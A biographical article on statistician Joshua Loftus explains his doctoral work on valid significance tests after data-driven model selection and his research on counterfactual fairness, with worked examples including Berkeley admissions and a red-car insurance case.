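# Joshua Loftus: a professional biography, from Stanford statistics to the London School of Economics

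## Education, academic posts and the ideas behind the work

Joshua Loftus is an American statistician and an assistant professor at the London School of Economics (LSE). He studies how significance tests, the standard way scientists judge whether a pattern in data is more than chance, go wrong when the researcher has used the same data to pick the pattern. He also uses models of cause and effect to work out when algorithms discriminate in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. *Research*, the publications page of his website, lists five papers under "Post-selection inference" and seven under "Causal models for fairness". LSE's page about him, *Dr Joshua Loftus*, gives both lines of research the same aim of reducing the impact of bias in data science, whether the bias harms people or makes scientific results impossible to reproduce.

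Loftus is a first-generation college graduate. After homeschooling he went to Kalamazoo Valley Community College, a two-year college in Michigan, and took an associate degree there in 2007. A bachelor's degree in mathematics from Western Michigan University followed in 2009, then a master's in mathematics from Rutgers University in 2011, with a concentration in computational biology. He finished a Ph.D. in statistics at Stanford in 2016, where he was also a biostatistics trainee and wrote a thesis on testing models chosen from the data. The posts since then are:

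- **2016–17:** Research Fellow, Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence) and University of Cambridge
- **2017–2020:** Assistant Professor, New York University (NYU)
- **2021 to the present:** Assistant Professor, Department of Statistics, LSE, and affiliate of LSE's Data Science Institute

LSE's *People* still had him at that rank in April 2026, during a sabbatical that took up the whole 2025/26 academic year.

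Short biographies of Loftus differ on some details, including his first post. Data Council's conference speaker page, *Joshua Loftus*, lists two titles for it, Research Fellow at the Turing Institute and Postdoctoral Researcher at Cambridge. The Spectator's author note, also titled *Joshua Loftus*, wrongly places the Turing Institute "at the University of Cambridge". The institute is in London, and Cambridge is one of its founding universities.

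Both biographies also call Loftus an assistant professor of statistics at NYU, without mentioning that the job was in the business school, Stern. Stern's web page for Loftus and Kusner's *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, a comment article first published in *Nature*, gives his field as "Information, Operations and Management Sciences". Loftus calls the department Technology, Operations, and Statistics, as does NYU Stern's *Johann Gaebler*, the school's page for a professor who arrived in 2026. The department almost certainly changed its name, and both names refer to the same job. Loftus was also an affiliate of NYU's Center for Data Science.

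### Regression, p-values and model selection

Regression, a widely used method in applied statistics, can find the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another, such as life expectancy from GDP per person in the countries of Asia in 2007. Loftus explains "best" physically in a blog post, *least squares as springs* (2020), which grew out of a student's question during a Zoom lecture. In his analogy, a vertical spring connects each point on the plot to a rigid rod, which comes to rest where all the pulls balance. The energy in a spring grows with the square of its stretch, so the rod settles on the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances, which is the line the standard method, least squares, computes. The analogy also explains why a country near one end of the plot, such as Afghanistan, can swing the whole line, because it pulls with more leverage than a country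 in the middle.

With more than one predictor (GDP and years of schooling, say), the rod becomes a flat sheet and the springs work as before. Each predictor has a coefficient, which is how much the prediction changes when that predictor increases by one unit and the others stay the same.

Two unrelated quantities will still show a slight slope in any finite sample, so an analyst needs a way to tell a real slope from an accidental one. The usual tool is the p-value, which is the probability, if there were no real effect, of a test result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose a coin lands the same way up nine times in ten tosses. A fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided about 2% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02. People often misread this as the probability that the coin is fair. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when its p-value is below 0.05.

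Using a significance threshold of 0.05 means accepting a 5% chance of a false positive, a significant result when no real effect exists. Loftus checked this in *Valid Inference after Model Selection and the selectiveInference R Package*, a talk from the NYU years, by repeatedly generating unrelated data. The test gave a false positive in 6% of the samples, close to the intended rate.

That 5% holds only if the analyst chose the test before looking at the data. In practice, analysts often start with many candidate variables and use the data to choose which ones go into the model, a step called model selection. The talk's example uses a dataset on sweets to ask which of eleven attributes, such as chocolate, caramel and sugar content, make a sweet popular. Loftus ran a common procedure that adds one attribute at a time, taking whichever most improves the prediction. It stopped at four attributes,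 some of them with significant p-values. He then told the audience that he had replaced the popularity scores with random numbers before he began, so none of the attributes had any real relationship to the scores.

The test doesn't account for the variable having been chosen as the strongest of several. If ten unrelated predictors each have a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one will is about 40%, as *P values and the search for significance* shows. In Loftus's own demonstration, selecting the largest of five effects, none of them real, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 26%.

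Analysts can't simply stop selecting models, because ordinary regression has no unique answer when there are more predictors than people. One medical dataset in the same talk has 7,399 genes and 240 patients with lymphoma. Analysts therefore need selective inference (or post-selection inference), meaning tests and intervals that stay valid after model selection. Loftus ties this need to the reproducibility crisis, citing a 2015 attempt by the Open Science Collaboration to repeat 100 psychology studies, in which only 36% of the repeats gave significant results. That figure doesn't show how much of the failure came from model selection, since small samples and the habit of publishing only successes would produce the same pattern.

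### Protected attributes, causal models and counterfactuals

The work on fairness starts from the protected attribute (written A), a characteristic such as race or sex on which a decision must not discriminate. Deleting A from the data often fails to prevent discrimination, because other variables carry the same information. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a home address, from which an algorithm can often guess a person's race.

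Deleting A can even create bias. In *Statistical aspects of algorithmic fairness*, a lecture at NYU, Loftus (2020) says that this sort of equal treatment "actually introduces unfairness where there was none", and uses car insurance as an example. Suppose aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, while women also like red cars but drive no worse than men. An insurer that never asks about gender and charges extra for red cars will then overcharge careful women.

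This story is a causal model, a graph and a set of equations stating which variables cause which, including the unobserved background causes, written U. The graph has arrows from gender and aggressiveness to the colour of the car, and from aggressiveness to accidents. Aggressiveness is the U, since the insurer can't see it. The equations specify how strong each effect is. Red cars do have more accidents in this model, but repainting them all blue would not change the number of accidents. Repainting them is an intervention, an action that sets a variable from outside the model.

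A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same individual had another variable been different. One example in the lecture is what would have happened if teachers, family and role models had encouraged Loftus, who enjoyed mathematics as a student, "toward a career in nursing or teaching". Nobody can observe the answer, and even a perfect experiment that randomly encouraged thousands of students would give only the average effect. An average of zero could mean that encouragement changes nothing or that it helps half the students and harms the other half. Loftus and colleagues accept that counterfactuals rest on assumptions that data cannot fully test, but they use them because, they argue, people commonly understand fairness as something owed to individuals. Counterfactual fairness, Loftus's best-known contribution, depends on counterfactuals.

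### Association and causation in the Berkeley admissions

Loftus and Kusner describe an American health-care algorithm that used each patient's past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had cost less because racism had kept them from getting treatment, so the algorithm rated them as healthier.

A much older case shows how hard it can be to choose between causal explanations, and Loftus opened the 2020 lecture with it. In the autumn of 1973, 12,763 people applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. About 44% of the men got in and about 35% of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell, who published their analysis in 1975, then looked at departments one at a time, since it was departments that made the decisions. These are the six largest:

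| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six departments, yet their overall rate was 15 percentage points lower. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Just over half the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. Of the 85 departments in the 1975 analysis, four showed a significant gap against women and six against men, and the three researchers cleared the admissions committees of discrimination.

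Comparing men and women within departments is right if sex affects the choice of department, the department affects the chance of admission, and no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and admission. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that a hidden factor might, such as the applicant's state of residence. Suppose that the women who applied to an engineering department were better prepared than the men, because only very determined women got that far. Equal admission rates would then mean that the committee was turning away stronger women in favour of weaker men, but this bias would not appear in the table.

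Half a century later, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) took up Kruskal's objection in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, using the figures for the six largest departments. They allowed for a hidden common cause of department choice and admission. If sex affected admission only through the choice of department, the records of men and women could differ only within certain limits, and a larger difference would be evidence of discrimination. They drew a million sets of admission probabilities consistent with the data, and all fell within the limits. This does not rule out discrimination, because models in which sex directly affects admission can also fit the figures. Bhadane and colleagues therefore call the question "undecidable" from the data available. The six departments cover only about a third of the applicants, but more data of the same kind would not settle the question without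 a measurement of the hidden cause.

Bickel and his co-authors concluded that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded and badly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues treat this as a claim about causes. They argue that the result can be unfair even if every committee behaved well, because applicants did not choose the society that shaped their choice of department. The lecture's diagram therefore includes socialisation and education as well as gender, subject and admission. They say it is "a judgement call" whether the route through choice of department counts as discrimination, and many analysts would treat that choice as free.

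After Berkeley, Loftus turns to redlining, the old practice of American lenders refusing mortgages in mostly black neighbourhoods. Because the lender turned down everyone in the marked districts, the gap in approvals between black and white applicants could vanish when they are compared within each neighbourhood, much as the gap at Berkeley does within departments. With redlining, the adjustment hides the discrimination, because the neighbourhood was the means of discriminating. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires knowing how the data came about. In *Doing Ethical Data Science*, a statement for LSE's Data Science Institute, Loftus describes his methods as a way to make human judgements "transparent and subject to scrutiny and discourse". A causal graph does this in a modest way, because two people who disagree about Berkeley can at least point to the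 arrow they disagree about.

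## Doctoral research at Stanford on testing models chosen from the data, to 2016

Loftus's doctoral thesis at Stanford, *Post-selection inference for models characterized by quadratic constraints* (2016), shows how to compute valid p-values for a regression model whose variables were chosen using the same data. Jonathan Taylor supervised it, and Emmanuel Candès, Joseph Romano and Robert Tibshirani served on the committee. In 1996 Tibshirani had introduced the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and drops many variables by setting their coefficients to exactly zero.

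The lasso prompted much of the new work on selective inference, but Loftus mostly studied forward stepwise selection, an older method that adds one variable at a time, as in the example of the sweets. In *A significance test for forward stepwise model selection*, Loftus and Taylor (2014) point out that theorists had recently paid the method little attention, while its use in medical papers was still growing.

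### Conditioning on the selection

An ordinary p-value compares a variable with a typical useless one. If a procedure picked the variable for looking strong, it should instead be compared with useless variables that also looked strong enough to be picked, which have larger test statistics. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) gives a simple example. Scientists measure many effects, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those whose estimates are above 1 or below -1. The usual test declares an effect significant if its estimate is above 1.96 or below -1.96. Among the tested effects that are truly zero, about 16% pass that cutoff instead of 5%, and the cutoff would have to rise to 2.41 to bring the rate back to 5%.

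Fithian and colleagues propose controlling the selective type I error, their term for the probability of a false positive given that the analyst chose to run the test. Their guiding principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked."

Splitting the data achieves this with no new theory. The analyst chooses the model on one half and tests it on the other, which played no part in the choice. But this reduces power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. Halving the sample shrinks an effect's expected z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) by a factor of about 1.4, so a test that would detect some effect 80% of the time on the full data detects it only about 51% of the time. The choice of model also gets worse, since it too rests on half the data. And a category with only a handful of people may have too few to put in both halves.

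Conditioning on the selection uses all the data for both jobs. Suppose that two independent predictors have z-scores of 2.5 and 2.0, ignoring signs, and the procedure picks the larger. If the analyst had chosen that predictor in advance, the p-value would be the probability that a useless predictor scores at least 2.5, which is 0.012. But this predictor could only have won by scoring more than 2.0. The right question is how often a useless predictor that scores above 2.0 also scores above 2.5:

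P(score above 2.5) / P(score above 2.0) = 0.0124 / 0.0455 = 0.27

So a result that looked significant is not unusual for the top-scoring predictor. The corrected p-value depends heavily on the second predictor's score. It would be 0.02 if that predictor had scored 0.5, and 0.76 if it had scored 2.4.

A simpler correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates and would give 0.025 here. The two corrections differ so much because Bonferroni's controls the error rate on average over all possible data sets, whichever predictor is selected, while conditioning controls it separately among the data sets in which this particular predictor is selected.

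Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) argue for the second guarantee in *Inference conditional on selection*, using a simulation in which one candidate has a real effect and the others have none. Bonferroni intervals designed to contain the true value at least 90% of the time did so 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a candidate with no effect was selected. If the candidates were social programmes in a trial, a government that picked the wrong programme would also tend to be overconfident about its effect. That seems a good reason to condition on the selection, though Neufeld and colleagues concede that the stricter guarantee can leave a test with almost no power.

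The ratio in the example comes from Loftus's earliest paper on the subject, *Inference in Adaptive Regression via the Kac-Rice Formula* (2013), written with Taylor and with Ryan Tibshirani of Carnegie Mellon University. The paper uses the Kac-Rice formula, which gives the expected number of times a random curve crosses a given level, to derive an exact p-value for the hypothesis that no predictor has any effect. An earlier test for the lasso was accurate only in the limit of large samples, but this one is exact at any sample size if the errors follow a normal distribution. The *Annals of Statistics* published the paper in 2016.

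In 2014 Loftus and Taylor repeated this test at every step of forward stepwise selection. One of their examples has 40 observations and ten categorical predictors, of which only two matter. The procedure selected those two first and then added a useless one. The ordinary test gave the useless predictor a p-value of 0.04, while the new test gave 0.16. However, the new test was exact only at the first step. At later steps it did not account for what the earlier choices implied about the data, and its p-values were too large.

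### Quadratic constraints and a slice through the data

In *Selective inference in regression models with groups of variables* (2015), Loftus and Taylor solved this problem with the method central to the thesis. They treat the full list of outcomes, y, as a single point in a space with one dimension per observation. The selection event is the region of that space where the procedure would have chosen the same model. A valid test compares the observed data only with other points in that region.

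The region has a simple description because forward stepwise selection works by comparing sums of squares. At each step the winning variable leaves a smaller sum of squared errors than any rival does, and each such comparison is a quadratic inequality in the data:

yᵀQy + aᵀy + b ≥ 0

Here the predictors and the chosen model determine Q, a and b. The selection event is the set of points that satisfy all the inequalities. In the example with two predictors, the only inequality is that the square of the first z-score is at least the square of the second.

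With 100 observations the region has 100 dimensions, and calculating probabilities over all of it is hard. Loftus and Taylor therefore look only along a line. To test one variable in the chosen model, they take the part of the data that this variable explains and the others do not. They call the size of that part T, measured in units of the noise. They then hold everything else about the data fixed and let the size vary, writing t for its possible values. Each inequality shrinks to one in a single unknown:

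at² + bt + c ≥ 0

The quadratic formula solves it. The values of t that satisfy every inequality form a set M, which in practice is almost always a single interval.

Without selection, T would follow a chi distribution, which for a single variable is just the distribution of a z-score with its sign removed. Selection cuts off the parts of that distribution outside M, and the p-value is the share of what remains that lies at or beyond the observed T:

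p = P(t is in M and t ≥ T) / P(t is in M)

In the two-predictor example, with the runner-up held at 2.0, the inequality becomes t² − 4 ≥ 0. M is then all values from 2 upwards, and the formula again gives 0.27.

The chi distribution applies only if the analyst knows the noise level or can estimate it from other data. Otherwise the test uses a truncated form of the F distribution that regression tests ordinarily use when the noise level is unknown. The inequalities along the slice are then no longer quadratic, so the software has to find the ends of the intervals numerically.

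The test checks whether a variable contributes to the best linear approximation that the chosen variables can give, so it does not require the linear model to be true. This makes it safer when the real relationship is curved, but Loftus and Taylor accept that it has less power when the relationship is linear.

### Groups of variables and cross-validation

Earlier methods for the lasso and forward stepwise selection used linear inequalities, which produce regions with flat sides. These methods work when variables enter the model one at a time. But a categorical variable such as region of residence takes up several columns in the data, one for each region. A procedure that treats the columns separately might include the North and leave out the South, while analysts usually want to include or exclude the whole group. The same is true of columns that together describe a curve, or of the genes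 in one biological pathway.

Comparing groups means comparing sums of squares over several columns, so the region has curved sides and requires the quadratic version. The procedure must also penalise large groups, which would otherwise be chosen too often because they have more columns to fit the noise. The penalty only changes a constant in each inequality. A common rule for when to stop adding variables, which weighs the model's fit against its size, adds only a few more inequalities.

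Cross-validation, perhaps the most widely used way of deciding how large a model should be, was harder to incorporate. It divides the data into parts, often five or ten, and predicts each part with a model fitted to the rest. The analyst then picks the model size with the smallest total squared error. In *Selective inference after cross-validation*, which he wrote alone, Loftus (2015) showed that this total is a quadratic function of the outcomes when the variables chosen in each round are held fixed. Choosing a model with five variables over one with six therefore amounts to another quadratic inequality, and the same method applies. According to the paper, nobody had previously shown how to do inference conditional on a model chosen this way. In its simulations, the test kept false positives at the intended rate and had reasonable power to detect real effects.

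### The California counties and a simulation

Loftus and Taylor tried the 2015 test on health data for the counties of California. The outcome was the logarithm of the years of life lost to early death, and forward stepwise selection chose 8 of 31 predictors:

| Step | Predictor | Ordinary p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80th percentile of income | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | Injury death rate | below 0.001 | 0.086 |
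| 3 | Chlamydia rate | 0.078 | 0.287 |
| 4 | Share obese | below 0.001 | 0.170 |
| 5 | Share receiving HbA1c (a diabetes blood test) | below 0.001 | 0.335 |
| 6 | Share with some college education | 0.005 | 0.864 |
| 7 | Teenage birth rate | 0.071 | 0.940 |
| 8 | Violent crime rate | 0.067 | 0.179 |

Five predictors have ordinary p-values below 0.05, but only income does after the correction. The other four are not necessarily false positives. Deaths from injury have a corrected p-value of 0.086, yet their link to the outcome is almost certainly real, because many of them are early deaths and count directly toward it. The example shows how much the correction changes the results, but with real data nobody knows which of the four predictors were false positives.

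Loftus and Taylor tested the method on simulated data, where they knew which effects were real. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 100 observations and 50 groups of two correlated variables. Five of the groups had real effects. Forward stepwise selection found all five in nearly 90% of the runs. When the first group it added was a real one, the test found it significant about 53% of the time, and over the next four steps the figure ranged from 45% to 64%. The selection procedure was therefore much more likely to find the real groups than the test was to confirm them. The simulation did not include data splitting, so it can't show how much power the method saves by comparison.

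### Software and the square-root lasso

The tests are available in *selectiveInference*, a free package for the statistical language R. Its six authors include Loftus, Taylor and both Tibshiranis, and the current version dates from September 2019 (Tibshirani, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2019).

Loftus also worked with Taylor and Xiaoying Tian on the lasso, whose penalty is hard to set without knowing how noisy the data are. In *Selective inference with unknown variance via the square-root LASSO*, Tian, Loftus and Taylor (2015) used a variant that avoids this problem and worked out valid tests for the variables it selects. *Biometrika* published the paper in 2018.

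*Selective inference after likelihood- or test-based model selection in linear models* (Rügamer and Greven, 2017) extended the quadratic method to more ways of choosing a model, including "significance hunting", in which the analyst keeps dropping the variable with the weakest test result. Two 2025 papers, *Conditional Selective Inference for the Selected Groups in Panel Data* and *Robust Inference Methods for Latent Group Panel Models under Possible Group Non-Separation*, use the same kind of truncated distribution for panel data, which follow the same people or firms over time. In both, the analyst first sorts the people or firms into groups that behave alike and then tests hypotheses about those groups.

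### Limits, and the answer of adding noise

Loftus says the main drawback of the cross-validation method is the amount of computation it requires, which he attributes to the complicated shape of the quadratic regions. He thinks perhaps the greatest limitation of selective inference in general is that it depends on a good selection procedure. If the procedure picks a poor model, the test result is still valid for that model but may reveal little about the true one. He argues that cross-validation eases this problem because it tends to choose good models in practice.

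The loss of power is probably more serious for users. Holding everything except T fixed makes the calculation possible but throws away information that could have helped the test. Loftus and Taylor acknowledged this in 2015 and said they were working on it. Markovic, Xia and Loftus's former supervisor, Taylor, made a similar criticism of his cross-validation paper in *Unifying approach to selective inference with applications to cross-validation* (2017). Loftus's method conditions on every intermediate model that cross-validation fits. With ten rounds and twenty possible model sizes, that makes 200 models, most of which the analyst never looks at. Markovic and colleagues add a little random noise to the errors, then condition only on the final model and the comparison of the errors.

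Adding noise to the selection has since become the standard remedy, following Tian and Taylor's proposal in *Selective inference with a randomized response* (2015). It helps most when the winner barely won. In the two-predictor example, the winner had to beat 2.0, so a score of 2.5 was only a little more than the minimum. Suppose instead that the analyst adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score before comparing them, and that the runner-up's noisy score is 2.0. The winner could then have passed 2.0 with a modest score and a lucky boost from the noise, so a score of 2.5 before the noise is stronger evidence. The p-value falls from 0.27 to about 0.06. However, the noise will sometimes make the weaker predictor win.

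Neufeld and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Danijel Kivaranovic and Hannes Leeb that, without added noise, confidence intervals from conditioning on the full selection have infinite expected width. They also report that adding a very small amount of noise shortens the intervals drastically. In their own simulation, noisy selection gave shorter intervals than data splitting for the same quality of selection.

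In their review, a good guide to where the method stood in 2026, they find no approach best in every case. Conditioning needs a selection procedure that can be written as a set of rules, so it doesn't work for an analyst who tries a few plots and chooses a model by eye, though data splitting does. Noisy selection also still needs new mathematics for each procedure, a complaint that *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) repeats. Two scientists who run the same noisy analysis on the same data may also test different variables, which some will dislike.

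Correcting for selection matters less when the effects are strong. When Neufeld and colleagues simulated picking a winner among candidates with no real differences, ordinary 90% intervals contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time. With large differences, the figure was 89%, because the right candidate nearly always won and there was little selection to correct for. In a data set with two clearly different types of blood cell, the ordinary method flagged 800 of 1,000 genes as differing between them, and the corrected methods flagged between 644 and 714.

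Researchers have recently been trying to make the corrections easier to use. The method in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) needs only a study's p-values, not the raw data, so a reader could in principle correct someone else's published results. The method involves adding noise, and the paper leaves open how much to add.

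## The Alan Turing Institute and the turn to algorithmic fairness, 2016-2017

Loftus's first paper on fairness, *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017), appeared in March 2017, the year after he finished his doctorate. It proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. According to a footnote, Loftus did the work as a research fellow at the Turing Institute, and he, Matt Kusner and Chris Russell contributed equally. Ricardo Silva was the fourth author.

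Kusner had a doctorate in machine learning from Washington University in St Louis and also worked on privacy and chemical modelling, according to Microsoft's page for Kusner's talk *Counterfactual Fairness*. Russell's background was in computer vision and Silva's in causal inference. All three held posts at both the Turing Institute and a university, Kusner at Warwick, Russell at Surrey and Silva at University College London (UCL). Loftus noted in the NYU lecture that by February 2020 Kusner had moved to UCL and Russell was still at Surrey. Silva was still at UCL in 2024.

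There seems to be no published account of how the four met, or of why Loftus took up fairness. Given their shared affiliation, they probably met through the institute. Silva (2024) writes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that he suggested the published form of the definition, and that the team first sent the paper to a conference other than NIPS (now NeurIPS), the machine-learning conference that accepted it.

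### The definition

Two existing standards of fairness had recently conflicted in a public dispute over COMPAS, a score American judges use when setting bail and parole. Journalists at ProPublica showed that the score wrongly marked black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. The company behind it answered that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, whatever their race. Both statements were true, and as Loftus and colleagues explain, no score can meet both standards except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

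Kusner and colleagues thought that both standards could be the wrong target, because both compare the score with the recorded outcome. If the police arrest one group more readily, the record is already biased, and a score can meet either standard while preserving that bias. They proposed a condition on the prediction instead. Write Ŷ for the prediction, X for what the decision-maker observes about a person besides the protected attribute A, and Ŷ(A←a′) for the prediction that the person would have received had A been a′. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

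P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every person, every possible prediction y and every other value a′. Both sides start from the same person's actual data. Comparing a black applicant with a white applicant who has the same exam score would be a different test, because the two may have reached that score from different starting points.

Computing the right-hand side takes three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

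1. Abduction: use the person's data to infer the background causes U.
2. Action: set A to the other value.
3. Prediction: keep U as inferred, and recalculate everything that A affects, including the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A, meaning variables that A does not affect, either directly or through other variables. Changing A leaves those variables the same, so a prediction calculated from them stays the same too. The background causes U are non-descendants by definition, which is why much of the method consists of estimating them.

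### The red cars in numbers

An insurer that overcharges owners of red cars illustrates this. In the 2017 version, the protected attribute is race. Suppose drivers are split equally between two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, and half of each group is careful (U = 0) and half aggressive (U = 1). A driver's taste for red cars is X = A + U. Aggressive drivers cost the insurer £400 a year more than careful ones, regardless of group. The insurer sees X but not U, and uses least squares to set the extra premium.

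| Group (A) | Aggressiveness (U) | Taste for red (X) | True extra cost | Premium from X alone | Premium from X and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | £400 | £200 | £400 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | £0 | £200 | £0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | £400 | £400 | £400 |

Without A, the best rule is £200 × X. Careful drivers in group 1 pay £200 too much, and aggressive drivers in group 0 pay £200 too little. For a careful driver in group 1, the insurer infers U = 0 from X = 1 and A = 1. Had this driver belonged to group 0, X would have been 0 and the premium £0, so the rule is unfair under the definition.

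With A included, least squares gives £400 × X − £400 × A, which equals £400 × U. Here the insurer has to use the protected attribute, A, to cancel A's influence on X.

Including A is enough only because group has no effect on accidents. Kusner and colleagues contrast this with a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Segregated housing links race to neighbourhood, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests as a result. A regression on race and neighbourhood would reproduce those extra arrests in its predictions. The city would need to estimate U and predict from U alone.

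### Law students and police stops

The main test used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their entrance exam score and earlier college grades. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex influence all of these, so a fair prediction could not use any observed variable directly. They instead built two fair models. One assumed a hidden quantity, "knowledge", which affects all the grades and scores but is independent of race and sex. The other subtracted from each score the part that race and sex predict, and used the remainder.

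| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Fair, from hidden knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, from remainders | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors are 5% to 6% higher than those of the model with all the features. The increase is small, but there was little accuracy to lose. Silva notes that these data are noisy and that even the real grades are hard to predict.

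Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when A affects the outcome itself. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024), Zhou, Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum loss, assuming that U is independent of A and that X and A together reveal it. The average squared error must rise by at least the variance of A times the average squared gap in expected outcome between people with the same U in different groups. For the red cars that gap is zero, so the error need not rise. If two equally large groups of students differed by 0.4 in expected outcome at every level of U, the squared error would rise by at least 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. In the law school test, the remainder model's squared error rose by about 0.08.

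To check fairness, the team assumed the hidden-knowledge model was true and simulated each student with a different race or sex. Predictions from the two ordinary models shifted when race changed but hardly moved with sex, which had only a weak link to the scores. The ordinary models are therefore unfair if the causal model is right, which the test can't establish. Kusner and colleagues defended the design as normal for causal methods. A referee in NIPS's reviews of *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) wanted to see what happens when the assumptions fail, such as when the data contain measurement errors. The same referee seems about right in finding the definition more convincing than the algorithm, and the algorithm more convincing than the experiments.

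A second example used New York police records of 38,609 stops of men in 2014. Police arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the black Hispanic men. The model used race and a hidden factor called "criminality" to explain what happened in a stop, and the team warned that the model had no solid theoretical basis. In the trade press, Morgan (2017) reported in *Human intervention* that evidence of criminality "was found to be similar across the different groups", but the model assumes that criminality is independent of race. Morgan also interviewed the social psychologist Marie-Claude Gervais, who welcomed the approach but doubted that it brought a solution much closer, because each public service has its own history of discrimination that the modeller would have to learn from experts.

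### When causal models disagree

The same four people addressed the dependence on a single causal model in a companion paper at the same conference, *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017). Its example is a university that picks students for an honours programme by predicting who will graduate on time. Paid work cuts into study time, and Asian-American students are less likely than others to have a job. One expert might say that race affects study time only through jobs, and another that it also has a direct effect. Someone who believes in strict meritocracy might refuse to adjust the hours studied. Each view leads to a different fair prediction, and it may be impossible to tell from the data which view is right.

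Requiring predictions to be exactly fair under every model tends to mean predicting the same thing for everyone. In the red car example, suppose one analyst thinks that belonging to group 1 raises X by 1, and another thinks it raises X by 0.5. A premium of £400 × (X − A) is fair under the first model and £400 × (X − 0.5A) is fair under the second, but the only linear rule that is exactly fair under both is a flat premium.

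Russell and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, ε. In every model on the list, the prediction may change by at most ε when A changes. The insurer could charge £400 × (X − 0.75A), and changing a driver's group would then change the price by £100 in either model. With a tolerance of £50, the insurer would have to cut the rate from £400 to £200. When a model involves chance, a second number, δ, sets how often the change may exceed the tolerance. The algorithm adds a penalty for unfairness to the usual prediction error and looks for the smallest penalty that meets the tolerance.

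They rejected averaging the fair predictions from all the models, because the average could be badly unfair under whichever model is true. In tests on the law students and on COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, they required the limit to hold for 95% of people under two causal models. Stricter limits reduced accuracy, but on the COMPAS data the predictions were still clearly more accurate than a constant one.

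One NIPS referee praised *When Worlds Collide* (2017) for tackling the main criticism of causal fairness, that users had to believe one model completely. Another pointed out that users still need a list of fully specified models, and asked where it would come from. The method helps when experts disagree about a few plausible models, but it offers no protection if all of them are wrong.

### Whether race can be a cause

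A deeper objection is that "the same person, but of another race" may not describe anything. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, takes her title from a television sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. She accepts that researchers can send employers identical applications under different names, but objects that such experiments reduce race to its outward signs. If history made race a social position, through slavery, segregation and unequal schooling, then a person's race can't be switched while everything else about them stays the same.

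Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. Each arrow in such a graph is supposed to represent a separate mechanism that could change without affecting the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means as a social status, so changing the arrow from sex to choice of department would also change what "sex" means in the graph. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, likewise conclude that most social categories may not allow the kind of intervention the method needs.

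Kusner and colleagues had answered an earlier form of the objection in 2017, calling it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treated an intervention on race as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even though making all of them together is not. One example is changing the name on a job application, which alters how the employer perceives the applicant's race. In 2024, Silva more bluntly called the argument an "old favorite zombie". These replies address the complaint that nobody can change a person's race, but they are weaker against Kohler-Hausmann, who already grants the practical point. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) turned to the perception of race and the common practice of equating its effect with discrimination.

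Lily Hu's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) illustrates the difficulty. Jamal is a black student with a grade average of 3.7, and the analyst must estimate the average of his white counterpart, Greg. It is 3.7 if only the name changes, 3.9 after correcting for the racial gap at Jamal's school, and 3.82 if Greg attends a mostly white school nearby and the correction uses the national gap. Hu argues that causal facts can't determine which Greg to use, since each gap is real, and that the choice depends on a prior judgement about what equality requires. The companion paper's method could treat the three versions of Greg as three models and require similar predictions under all of them, but someone would still have to decide which versions to include.

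The team's treatment of the Berkeley admissions figures supports Hu's point. In the 2017 supplement they judged the higher rejection rate for women acceptable if the choice of department was under the applicant's control. They also gave a variant of the definition that corrects only for the unfair paths in the graph. A year later, discussing the same figures, they emphasised how far society shapes that choice. Counterfactual fairness can be used to express either judgement, but not to decide which is right.

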